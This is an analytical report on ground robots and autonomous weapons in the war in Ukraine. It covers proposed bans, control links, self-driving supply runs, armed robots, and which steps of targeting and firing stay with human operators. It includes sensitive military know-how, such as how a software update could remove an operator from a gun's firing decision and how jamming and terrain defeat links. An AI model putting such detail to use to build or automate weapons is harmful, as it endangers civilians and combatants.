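One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

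The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely to stop being a legitimate target than a bus, which may be one while it carries soldiers in the morning but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

A ban based on the type of target should survive wartime pressure better than a reliability standard, because officials can shorten a reliability test or lower its threshold without outsiders noticing. The ban would still be hard to enforce if a software update could add people to a weapon's list of targets.

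Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls on states to negotiate a binding agreement within one year, and treats the choice of forum as less important than starting. The campaign worries that a narrow focus on legal compliance plays down the broader importance of human control over force, so even a weapon that passed every reliability test would not satisfy it.

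The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement by August 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the number that supported moving to negotiations at 76. Before a UN conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, as saying the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

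Both organisations say autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield. But according to Al-Monitor (2026), experts in August 2026 knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Both claims can be true because weapons like Harpy attack equipment. The lack of a confirmed case after more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine is weak evidence against the prediction that pressure quickly overwhelms restraint, because outsiders would struggle to confirm such a case.

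### Why the checks might hold

Rushing makes sense in the two-army table only if *A* is greater than *F*. A shared flaw can make *F* very large, for example by causing an army's robots to shoot most of one of its own battalions. The enemy would also have a strong incentive to cause such a failure, by hacking the robots or learning how to trick them. If rushing would gain an advantage worth 100 soldiers' lives but lose an expected 150 to failures, the army should test its weapon even when the enemy does not.

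This reply is strong when failures are frequent and hurt the army using the weapon. It is weaker for a flaw that appears on one night in 1,000, because the army may see two years of good results and conclude that *F* is close to zero. Civilian deaths add to *F* only to the extent that the army cares about them. An army close to defeat may also accept almost any *F* for a chance to survive.

Armies can also relieve much of the pressure from jamming by automating the driving and leaving the decision to fire with a person. Remote driving needs continuous video, whereas a decision to fire may need only a picture and a yes or no. Scharre makes this point about the radar-hunting drone, which could send an image of the target and its surroundings over a low-bandwidth link and wait for approval. If video needs 2 megabits per second and the jammed link carries only 50 kilobits per second, the operator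 can't drive, but a 100-kilobyte picture still arrives in 16 seconds. Automated driving also helps with the shortage of people because it gives operators more time to consider each attack.

If the link fails completely, the robot can hold its fire. The army may lose the robot as a result, but robots are supposed to be expendable, and losing one is less serious than losing a crew ordered not to shoot. The argument for accepting unreliable robots therefore also supports human control.

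Holding fire is much harder to accept when soldiers depend on the gun for protection, or when the target moves too fast for an operator to approve each shot. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and several may arrive together. The hunter-killer pair addresses this problem, and armies will probably give up human approval here first.

The targets in that case are machines, so an army could let software shoot at drones while a person still decides on every attack against people. The ICRC's proposed limits would probably allow a gun that fired only at purpose-built military drones, though the many commercial models at the front would be harder to classify. The gun may also be able to hit people, and then only its software and the army's rules would keep it from firing at them.

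## How much the robots do without an operator

Ukrainian units have begun to automate their robots' driving, and two claims to a world first appeared in late 2026. On nearly all missions, though, a person still steers the robot the whole way. Automating the driving could relieve some of the pressure to automate the guns.

### A supply run under remote control

An operator with the callsign Sayka, from the Ukrainian unit K-2, told the news outlet NV that "piloting is the smallest part" of the job. Before a run, the crew has to choose a robot, a communications link, a route and a launch time, and decide how to change the route if something goes wrong. Sayka said that driving the same way every day stops working after three days. K-2 also takes care to hide its operators, because they are far more valuable targets than the robots.

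On a run to a position 15 kilometres away, for example, the crew flies a drone along the route to look for fresh craters, mines and enemy aircraft before launching the robot. The robot's cameras send video to the operator's screen, and commands travel back over the same link. If the picture and the command together take half a second, a robot moving at 8 kilometres per hour travels about a metre before it can respond to what the operator sees, and about two metres at 15 kilometres per hour. The operator therefore has to slow down whenever the delay grows or the picture gets worse. At an average of 8 kilometres per hour, the outward trip takes almost two hours, and the crew has to keep the link working throughout.

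Ukrainian crews have four kinds of link, and each fails in its own way.

| Link | Path of the signal | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Straight from an antenna to the robot | Hills, buildings and ditches block it, and jamming drowns it out |
| Satellite | From a terminal on the robot to a satellite, then over the internet | It needs open sky, has limited capacity for video and depends on the provider |
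| Fibre-optic cable | Through a thin cable that unwinds behind the robot | The cable can snag or break, and its length limits the robot's range |
| Airborne relay | By radio to a drone overhead, which passes the signal on | The drone's battery runs down, and the enemy can shoot it down |

Terrain alone can break a radio link. Jorge Rivero's bomb-disposal team in Afghanistan regularly lost contact with its robot behind buildings and in ditches. Rivero wrote for the Modern War Institute that this was the most common reason the team's missions failed, and that the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. Ukrainian operators face the same problem as well as jamming, including from their own side.

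Satellite links get around hills, but their upload capacity can be a limit because most of the data on a supply run travels from the robot to the operator. Bidochko reports that Starlink's upload capacity is often too low for continuous video from combat robots, even without jamming. Crews also need backup radios and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

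On the 15-kilometre run, the crew might start with direct radio, switch to Starlink when a ridge blocks the signal, and send up a relay drone if Starlink becomes unreliable. Much of this switching still seems to be manual, since the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automatic switching as a near-term priority. A second link helps a great deal if the two fail for different reasons. If radio and Starlink were each down 10% of the time, independently, both would be down only 1% of the time. But a deep ravine can block the radio signal and much of Starlink's view of the sky at once, so the real benefit is smaller.

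### When the link drops

A robot without self-driving software is stuck when its last link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware* reports that operators lose control of robots when a single critical channel disappears, which suggests that many have no working backup. While the robot sits in the open, the crew can try to restore the signal, fly a relay drone closer or send another robot to tow it.

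In March 2026, the commander of Ukraine's Signum battalion said that soldiers on foot were accompanying many of Russia's ground robots after Russian forces lost access to Starlink, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*. This defeats much of the robots' purpose, since the escorts have to cross the same dangerous ground as the soldiers the robots were meant to replace.

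Ukraine also depends on a satellite service that it doesn't control. *Restrictions on Starlink* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026, restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to cut off Ukrainian drones at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres per hour. Ground robots should have been too slow to be affected, but a complete shutdown would have cut off every robot that used the service. *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (Meduza, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said the next morning that Starshield was working again, but that nobody in the United States took responsibility. Militarnyi wrote on 16 October that the service had still not fully recovered.

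Tencore, the maker of the Termit, presented a module called AI KIT in October 2026. If jamming or terrain cuts a robot's link to the operator, the module lets it continue along its route or return to base by itself instead of waiting, according to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026) ("Ukraine's Tencore creates a ground-drone ecosystem and presents an autonomous control module").

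Returning is usually easier, because the robot can retrace the path it recorded on the way out. Continuing may get the water to the soldiers, but no operator can steer the robot around a new mine. Stopping carries the least risk of running somebody over, so it suits a delivery robot in a city, but in the kill zone it makes the robot a stationary target for drone pilots.

### How a robot drives itself along a prepared route

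Lava's October run near Kharkiv involved much more autonomy than an automatic return. Another robot first mapped the route with a lidar, which times the reflections of its laser pulses. A reflection that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from a surface 15 metres away, because light travels the 30 metres there and back in that time. Measurements taken in different directions as the scanner moves combine to form a three-dimensional model of the road and its surroundings.

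The supply robot then has to work out where it is on that model. Jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable near the front. The robot can instead estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels or tracks, but they slip in mud and the errors add up. A 1% error over a 20-kilometre route is 200 metres, enough to put the robot in the wrong field.

Self-driving vehicles usually correct such errors by comparing what their sensors detect with the map. If a robot's sensors pick up a ruined wall 12 metres sooner than its estimated position predicts, the software moves the estimate forward by 12 metres. It can correct the estimate again at each recognisable feature, which limits the error. Open steppe has fewer of these features, and one stretch of track looks much like the next.

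Once the software has determined the robot's position, it steers towards a point just ahead on the stored path, and repeats this as the robot moves. If the cameras detect an obstacle that was not there during the scan, the software plans a detour and then steers the robot back to the path.

The German company Apex.AI and the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision supplied the technology for Lava's run, InternetUA reports. Lava helped set the technical requirements and took part in the field trials, according to h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) ("Ground robot with AI covers 93% of a route in the Kharkiv sector").

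The 93% figure leaves out the scanning trip, in which a robot had to cross the same kill zone before the supply robot could drive itself. If Sayka is right that a daily route stops working after three days, a crew that makes one delivery a day needs four trips to deliver three loads. Using the map for 20 deliveries would make the extra trip almost negligible, but it would also give Russian pilots 20 chances to learn the route. A crew could scan several routes and alternate between them, but each scan would then go out of date between uses.

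### What stops the software

A map shows the ground as it was on the day of the scan. If a shell later leaves a crater in the road, the robot's cameras may detect it and the software may find a way round. A crater full of rainwater is harder to recognise because it can look like a shallow puddle.

Buried mines and soft mud are harder to detect, since the surface may look the same as safe ground. A human operator watching the robot's cameras would miss many of them too. But the operator may know that a drone crew saw a mine being laid, or that another robot sank at the same spot the night before. The software can use that information only if somebody enters it into the map.

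On the October run, the operator took over in dense vegetation, which is difficult for self-driving systems because tall grass and thin branches can resemble a solid obstacle. Cautious software stops at them, even when a human driver would recognise that the robot can push through. If engineers make the software less cautious, it may drive into a fence or a fallen tree.

Kopach estimates that AI can handle 20–30% of typical routes, which could mean about a quarter of the distance on each route or about a quarter of all routes. If it means distance, an operator would still drive about 15 kilometres of a 20-kilometre run, compared with 1.4 kilometres in October. If it means whole routes, a unit could assign a few easy routes to software and keep its operators for the rest. Either way, the October route was much easier for software than a typical one.

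To improve the software, developers will need examples of the conditions that stop it. An article in War on the Rocks lists scarce data, too few places to test and brittle system designs among the barriers to real autonomy. Ukraine has more footage of driving under fire than almost any other country, but still has to turn it into training data.

Self-driving robots also need a radio link wherever the software can't continue and an operator has to take over. Reception is often worst in these places. An overgrown ravine, for example, is hard to drive through and also blocks radio signals. Even if automation removes the need for a connection during most of a mission, the robot can still be stranded if it has no signal for the few minutes when it needs an operator. A crew could reduce this risk by planning the handover points in advance and flying a relay drone above them.

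### Two claims to a world first

Lava announced its run on 28 October, and the reports that followed clearly stated that an operator had driven 1.4 kilometres. A month later, the regiment published a video on Facebook, and coverage mostly left out the operator. Charter 97 repeated the claim that the robot had travelled almost 20 kilometres without an operator's participation. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* described nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention".

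Both sets of reports almost certainly describe the same run, since the unit, the method and the distance match. Ninety-three percent of 20 kilometres is 18.6 kilometres, which Militarnyi rounded to 19 in its October headline and others could have rounded to "almost 20". The software probably drove that far, but a person could intervene and did. Mukhina's report on Lava's run, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026), uses a photograph of a robot from another National Guard unit, the 2nd Shostka Regiment.

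Tencore makes the rival claim. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that the company tested its navigation system on a combat mission with the 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade, and the headline calls this the world's first AI-controlled ground-robot mission. Katola attributes that claim to Tencore and describes a 17-hour route with more than one robot. Three weeks earlier, in an interview published on 11 November, Tencore had said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first, and it did not name the unit.

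If Tencore's summer mission was the one with Achilles, Tencore was ahead of Lava by at least several weeks. If the Achilles mission came later, Lava may have been ahead of it but was still behind Tencore's summer mission. Who was first also depends on what counts as a first, because American vehicles with self-driving software had been in Ukrainian combat zones since October 2025, although soldiers mostly drove them by remote control.

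The two results are hard to compare because Lava reported a share of distance, while the main figure for the Achilles mission is a duration. A robot can spend much of a 17-hour mission waiting for drones to leave. Tencore designed AI KIT to take over when the operator's link fails, which implies that an operator could normally intervene while the link was working, though not during a complete loss of contact.

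Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) attributes the savings figure to a combat unit's statistics and reports that Tencore is moving towards mass production. If the module cuts the loss rate per mission by 30%, a robot's average life rises by about 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). A robot that would have lasted three or four missions would then last between four and six.

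That would be a substantial gain for a piece of software and a few sensors. It is plausible, because a robot that can drive home after losing its link is no longer stranded in the open, exposed to drones. But the maker has an interest in reporting a large gain. A fair test would send robots with and without the module along the same routes in the same weeks. If the unit used the module mainly on good roads, those robots might have survived more often even without it.

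### Forterra's Lancers

The American company Forterra has tried self-driving vehicles in Ukraine on a larger scale. Its Lancer, a petrol-driven Polaris all-terrain vehicle with added sensors and computers, carries up to 750 kilograms. The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Forterra had deployed more than 100 of them by July 2026. In nine months they completed more than 1,100 missions, including 52 casualty evacuations, and drove more than 2,500 miles.

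The company's figures work out to roughly 3.7 kilometres per mission. The Lancers carried 777,440 pounds of cargo, or about 320 kilograms per mission, which is less than half of what each can hold. With 100 vehicles, the average is 11 missions per vehicle in nine months. The Termit that made 18 sorties in one month did more than that, although some Lancers may have arrived late in the period, which would lower their average. Soldiers told TechCrunch that they wanted more Lancers at a lower price. They had lost a few, including some that got stuck in deep mud, and the vehicles are too valuable to use as freely as drones.

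Although Forterra built the Lancer to drive itself, Ukrainian soldiers mainly drove it remotely in combat zones. Adding a Starlink antenna made it useful to them by giving the operator a better link. One soldier said that the crew has to respond to enemy threats as they appear, "which the autonomy doesn't know how to do yet".

The soldier's complaint is about judgement under attack, which is a separate problem from navigation. When an FPV drone appears, an operator might try to save the vehicle by driving under trees, speeding up, turning back or abandoning the load. The best choice depends on where the drone is heading and whether its pilot has seen the robot. Software trained to avoid obstacles may ignore the drone or stop the vehicle, and either response could result in the vehicle's loss.

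Forterra is trying to combine conventional robotics software with generative AI so that its vehicles can react to a wider range of situations. AI is improving quickly, and such a system may soon recognise most drones that its cameras can see, but it would still need cameras that point at the sky, enough onboard computing power and a way to learn which reactions work. In the meantime, Lava has found a simpler use for self-driving. The Lancer's software drives while the crew watches for drones, mines and ambushes, which the software can't handle.

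### How many robots one operator can handle

Bidochko reports that each additional drone in Ukraine generally requires another operator. Ground-robot missions may need even more people, because another crew often flies a drone overhead. Ark Robotics, which supplies robots to Ukrainian brigades, wants to let one person control thousands of aircraft and ground robots, according to Briefly's *Robotics industry insider says the future is one soldier backed by AI*. Lava's more modest plan is for one operator to manage a group of supply and combat robots.

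The October run allows a rough estimate of how many robots one operator could handle. The operator drove 7% of the distance, but a larger share of the time, because difficult stretches take longer. If the robot averaged 8 kilometres per hour under software and 2 kilometres per hour under the operator, the operator drove for about 23% of the time. One operator could then in theory handle up to four robots, compared with 14 if the share of time were also 7%.

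Even four robots would be too many for one operator if they needed help at random moments. At least two would need the operator at once for about 23% of the mission, leaving at least one waiting in the open. With two robots, this would happen only about 5% of the time. On a typical route, if software can drive for only a quarter of the time, both robots would need the operator at once more than half the time. It therefore looks realistic for one operator to handle two or three robots on good, prepared routes in the near future. Handling thousands would require software that almost never needs help with driving.

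Ukraine officially aims for what the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* calls "Level 4" automation, in which software handles most processes but a human operator always makes the final decision to move. A robot that continues its route after losing all contact fits this description only if the operator's initial decision to move covers the rest of the trip. That seems reasonable for a robot carrying water, but it is a much larger permission for one carrying explosives.

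### The 1 percent estimate

Achi Takagama, the chief executive of Ark Robotics, estimates that no more than 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Bidochko repeated the estimate in September 2026. Takagama had said much the same in late 2025, saying in Business Insider's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped* that armed forces "want a hundred percent reliability and the AI is just not there".

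The figure is an informed guess about all kinds of combat technology, of which ground robots are only a small part. Bidochko refers to the share of systems, while Briefly's summary of the interview, *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped*, gives under 1% of actual use at the front. These shares could differ a lot, and the Lancers show that such a gap is possible. If half of an army's robots had self-driving software but those robots' crews switched it on for one mission in 50, only 1% of all missions would use it.

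The term "truly autonomous" is also ambiguous. If it means that a robot completes a whole mission without help, Lava's October run doesn't qualify, because it needed help for 1.4 kilometres. A looser definition that counts any steering by software would include a robot that backs out of a jammed area by itself. Bidochko notes that most of the systems people call autonomous follow predetermined paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions.

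Takagama's commercial interest could bias the estimate in either direction. We would normally expect someone who sells autonomous robots to exaggerate how well they work, which makes the low estimate more credible. But Ark is also developing Frontier, a program for coordinating thousands of machines, and benefits if customers think existing products fall short. Takagama acknowledges that Frontier is not fully autonomous either.

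Ukraine's mission count allows a rough check of the "under 1%" figure. One percent of the 31,398 missions in October 2026 would be 314, or about ten a day. It would be surprising if ten supply runs a day involved no operator, given that Lava was celebrating a run with one intervention. It is quite plausible that software did some of the steering on that many, since a unit had already used AI KIT enough to compile statistics on it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes full autonomy as an aspiration and finds more progress in partial autonomy, particularly in aircraft. The figure is therefore probably right for fully self-driven ground missions, but it may already be out of date for partly self-driven ones, and mass production of AI KIT could make it badly wrong for those within months.

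### What is in use and what is on trial

Only simple driving functions have moved beyond trials, and only on some robots. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Function | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the route and launch time | People |
| Steering on unprepared or difficult ground | People, by video |
| Following a set path and avoiding simple obstacles | Software on some robots, with an operator in reserve |
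| Driving most of a long route from a 3D map | Software, on trial |
| Continuing or returning after the link fails | Software that Tencore is preparing for mass production |
| Reacting to drones and ambushes | People |
| Loading and unloading | People |
| Managing several robots at once | Planned for one operator with software support |

Lava wants to extend self-driving to casualty evacuation next. A robot that keeps going after it loses contact would be especially valuable there, because a wounded soldier can't wait for the signal to return. But stopping in dense vegetation would also be much worse than on a supply run. Until the software can handle far more than 20–30% of typical routes, a crew would need an operator on standby for the whole journey and a backup link.

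## Armed ground robots and who decides to fire

Ukrainian units accept that they may lose armed robots, like cargo robots, to mud or drones, but there is little sign so far that they accept ground robots that select their own targets. In the best-documented operations, from late 2024 to autumn 2026, soldiers drove the robots and gave the command to fire. Software now does much of the work leading up to that command, and soldiers remain in charge of it partly because of a rule that an army could change.

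### Khartiia's assault and a surrender

In the first week of December 2024, Khartiia attacked a fortified Russian position near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with about 30 drones and no infantry in the first wave. Around half a dozen were ground robots carrying machine guns or explosives, according to The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*. Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive* mentions dozens of robots with machine guns, but that figure probably includes the aerial drones.

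The brigade's commander gave the units a week to organise the attack, and they rehearsed it three times. Every machine had its own pilot. Including planners and support staff, just under 100 soldiers took part, about three for each drone. One of the planners' main worries was that an early Russian strike would set off the explosive robots and destroy the rest of the force.

That didn't happen, but the mud caused trouble. A sergeant in the robot platoon told UNITED24 Media, for *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, that an explosive robot got stuck on its way to the target and a gun robot on its way back. Those two were about a third of the ground robots. The brigade still counted the assault as a success, and infantry moved in immediately afterwards to take the position. Officers had planned for some of the machines to fail, much as they would on a supply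 run.

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported that robots had captured a position in the Kharkiv region that neighbouring units had twice failed to take. FPV drones and explosive ground robots hit the fortifications first. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025) reports that when another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the surviving Russians surrendered before the robot could explode. Drones then guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* adds that infantry entered the position only after the surrender.

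The account comes from the brigade, which had an obvious interest in publicising it, but it describes the decision that matters most for safety. When the robot was close enough to kill the men in the dugout, its operator saw that they had stopped fighting, and held off, whereas a robot programmed to explode on arrival would have killed them.

### Forty-five days at one post

A Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, carried out the longest known mission by an armed ground robot. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that its operator was about ten kilometres away and that someone confirmed each threat the drones spotted before the operator fired. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian army's news agency, ArmyInform, reports that no Russian got through and no Ukrainian soldier died.

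The 45-day mission was not continuous. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the strike company NC13, told Business Insider in *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought* that the robot served at several positions, at the request of a local command post, and left every two days for about four hours of maintenance. Twenty-two such stops would have kept the gun away for 88 of 1,080 hours, or 8% of the time, not counting the drive. The company later bought spare batteries and cut each stop to two hours.

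The dates also conflict, with Business Insider placing the mission in December 2025 and Washington Technology in the previous summer. December can't be right, because the mission lasted 45 days and ArmyInform reported on it on the 24th of that month. That length was exceptional, as most such robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026).

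The operator decided to fire, but apparently relied on a drone crew to identify what was moving. If that crew had mistaken a returning Ukrainian patrol for Russians, the operator could have shot the patrol even if he or she was careful and the gun worked perfectly. Human control over this robot therefore depended on at least two people and the link between them.

### Kinburn Spit and Lyman

Armed missions became more varied in 2026. In January, three Russian soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a Droid with a lighter machine gun. In May, the 100th Mechanised Brigade used one robot as a distraction while another took 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter. After an attack in July, a commander said every robot had come back undamaged. In The Public's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*, the same commander cites intercepted radio traffic in which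 Russian soldiers reported machine-gun fire without realising it came from robots.

On 13 July 2026, Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced its robot landing on Kinburn Spit with a video of the robot's machine gun firing at something beyond the beach (Newdick, 2026, *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat*). The OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Robotic Assault on Kinburn Spit* (2026) lists the robot as remotely operated.

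It is unclear whether any Russian troops were still on the spit during the landing. Newdick notes that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had reported in June that they had left. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Just Organized The First All-Robot D-Day*, dates the landing to 25 June, the day Ukraine's southern command said that the evacuation of surviving Russians was continuing. Axe also describes several robots, while Newdick describes one, and calls the landing probably "more an experiment than a serious military operation". The landing shows that Ukraine can put a remotely fired gun on a hostile beach, but provides little evidence of how well such a gun would perform in combat there.

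The largest reported attack took place in autumn 2026 near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, and most public information about it comes from Russian sources. Russian Telegram channels said that Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps had sent 28 armed robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight packed with explosives. According to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, the channels claimed that Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots and that FPV and bomb-dropping drones stopped them.

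No Ukrainian infantry took part in the attack. The robots cost $10,000 to $30,000 each, so losing all 28 would have cost $280,000 to $840,000, plus the weapons. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building so many more robots.

A defeated robot assault can still leave a hazard. The 18 rocket-carrying robots would have carried 36 rockets in total. If Russian drones disabled some of the robots without destroying them, live rockets and explosive charges may still be in the fields, endangering soldiers of either army and, later, farmers. The reports don't mention any way of making these weapons safe from a distance.

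### From detection to firing

A remote weapon station replaces a gunner at the gun with cameras, motors and an electric trigger. Ukraine's Wolly, a typical example, weighs 30 kilograms, holds a 7.62 mm machine gun and has hit people more than 900 metres away, according to *The Wolly* by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Bidochko reports that the robot at Kinburn carried one. In Ukrinform's *Mykolaiv Territorial Defense troops test Wolly remote fire control module*, a soldier from the Kinburn battalion explains that a crew can also put the Wolly on a tripod and control it through a cable.

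Before a mission, the crew zeroes the gun by adjusting the sight until the aiming mark matches where the bullets land. Hours of driving over craters could plausibly shift that alignment by one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree. At 600 metres, this error moves a shot by 60 centimetres, enough to miss a soldier or hit the person next to him.

Suppose a soldier walks out of a treeline 600 metres from the robot. A camera picks up the movement, and software draws a box around it and alerts the operator. The operator zooms in and decides what the figure is. If the operator chooses to attack, the software locks on and keeps the gun pointed at the moving soldier. A computer then corrects the aim, because in the second or so that a bullet takes to arrive, it falls nearly five metres below the line of the barrel and the soldier walks another metre and a half. When the operator gives the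 command, the trigger mechanism fires the gun. The operator then watches the picture to decide whether to fire again.

AI helps most with the first and last parts of that sequence. An operator who has watched an empty road for six hours may miss a movement that software would catch. Tracking also avoids much of the harm from a slow link. With a half-second delay, a soldier running at four metres per second is two metres from where the operator sees him, so shots aimed by hand would usually miss. Software on the robot avoids that delay because it works directly from the camera.

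The software recognises less than some descriptions imply. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* credits the robot with "enemy personnel recognition". In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*, Yurii Poritskyi, who runs the robot's maker, DevDroid, said more precisely that one mode raises an alert when anything in the scene moves and another detects people. Developers trained the system on combat footage, in which most people were presumably soldiers, but detecting a person is a different task from identifying which side the person is on.

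Distance makes that second task hard for a human too. DevDroid's daytime camera can detect people at up to 1,000 metres and its thermal camera at 600 to 700. On a hypothetical camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a ten-degree view, a person 1,000 metres away is about 20 pixels tall and five or six wide. That is enough to show that somebody is there, but not whether he is holding a rifle or a spade. Zooming in to a two-degree view makes the figure five times larger, if the link can carry a sharp picture. A thermal image shows warmth and shape, so it can easily fail to show the colour of an armband or a white cloth.

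### What keeps the operator in charge

A step stays with the operator by design if the gun can't perform it alone, and only by rule if the gun could perform it but the army forbids it. Makers rarely publish enough about their control systems to show for certain which applies, but their descriptions allow a reasonable estimate for current Ukrainian guns.

| Step | Who does it | What keeps the operator involved |
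|---|---|---|
| Noticing movement | Software, a drone crew or the operator | Nothing |
| Deciding that a person is a lawful target | The operator, often with a drone crew | The software's limits, and rules |
| Tracking the target and correcting the aim | Software | Nothing |
| Giving the command to fire | The operator | The control program as delivered, and rules |
| Calling off an attack | The operator | A working link |

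The command to fire is the weakest point. The operator's tap on a tablet becomes an electrical signal to the trigger. If that signal has to pass through a separate circuit that only the operator's controls can close, the gun would have to be rebuilt to fire without the operator. A software update could be enough to remove the operator from the decision if the computer that tracks the target also drives the trigger. The ministry's descriptions of the Wolly and the Droid don't mention a separate circuit.

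Sari's comparison in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) suggests that Ukrainian weapon stations are close to being able to fire without an operator. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without an operator's input. Ukrainian stations already search, detect, track and aim, but the operator still judges the threat and fires. That judgement is much easier to automate for Phalanx, because very few things that fly at a ship at missile speed are harmless.

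Some makers want more autonomy. According to EurAsian Times, Poritskyi said DevDroid's mission was partly to "teach turrets to kill Russian soldiers on Ukrainian soil without human involvement", although the turret still needed an operator's command. The company also hopes to build robots that travel to a place by themselves, watch for advancing soldiers, engage them if necessary and return. Such a robot would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition unless an operator approved each attack. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New Robot Fires Grenades Without Seeing the Target* reports that the makers of another robot, which carries a grenade launcher, advertise "autonomous and semi-autonomous movement and targeting modes".

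Weapons used against drones are more automated. According to Army Technology, more than ten Ukrainian units use an AI turret that detects and tracks fibre-optic drones and calculates how to hit them faster than a person could.

A Ukrainian manufacturer says aerial drones have already killed once without a human deciding to fire. In a test around the middle of 2024, it says, ten small quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the account from New Scientist and describes the test as a one-off. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* explains that an operator launches the drones into a defined area, where software treats whatever it recognises as a target. No outside source has confirmed the deaths, and the manufacturer may gain customers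 from the story. The method is still believable, though, and no part of it is specific to aircraft.

### The rules on firing

A deputy battalion commander in the 33rd Mechanised Brigade, callsign Afghan, told the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that many limits on the robots' autonomy are self-imposed for reasons of ethics and humanitarian law. Robots can move and detect the enemy on their own, but they might "misidentify the wrong person or attack a civilian", so an operator makes the final decision. Officials of the 3rd Army Corps gave Washington Technology much the same account.

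The most detailed written version is a set of guidelines for Ukraine's forces, which the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call published as *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025). For an autonomous system, the guidelines require "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. Under the guidelines, crews should suspend an attack if they doubt that the target is military, confirm targets from two independent sources where feasible, and record the video and the commands. A robot that loses contact should switch to a safe mode by returning, shutting down or disabling itself.

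A gun that followed all of this would hardly count as autonomous, since a person would approve both the target and the timing. The guidelines are recommendations, however. Their launch checklist includes the operator's final decision on engagement, but a crew may launch without confirming every point if a superior commander authorises it.

Units can also create risks that no maker has examined by changing the weapon station on a robot. Rozouvan reports that Tencore's Roman Tkachenko told Janes the company sometimes sees videos of its robots carrying a different station from the one delivered. Even if the vehicle and the gun each work well, a new pairing can change how the robot absorbs recoil, how far the gun can turn and what happens when the link fails.

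### The Uran-9 and Israel's remote guns

Russia's trial of the Uran-9 in Syria shows how an armed robot can fail while a person is nominally in control of it. The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher from a defence ministry institute, listed its faults at a conference in St Petersburg in 2018. Operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The control link worked over only 300 to 500 metres among buildings, instead of several kilometres. The cannon repeatedly misfired or jammed, the sights could detect targets only within about two kilometres, and the vehicle could not fire accurately on the move.

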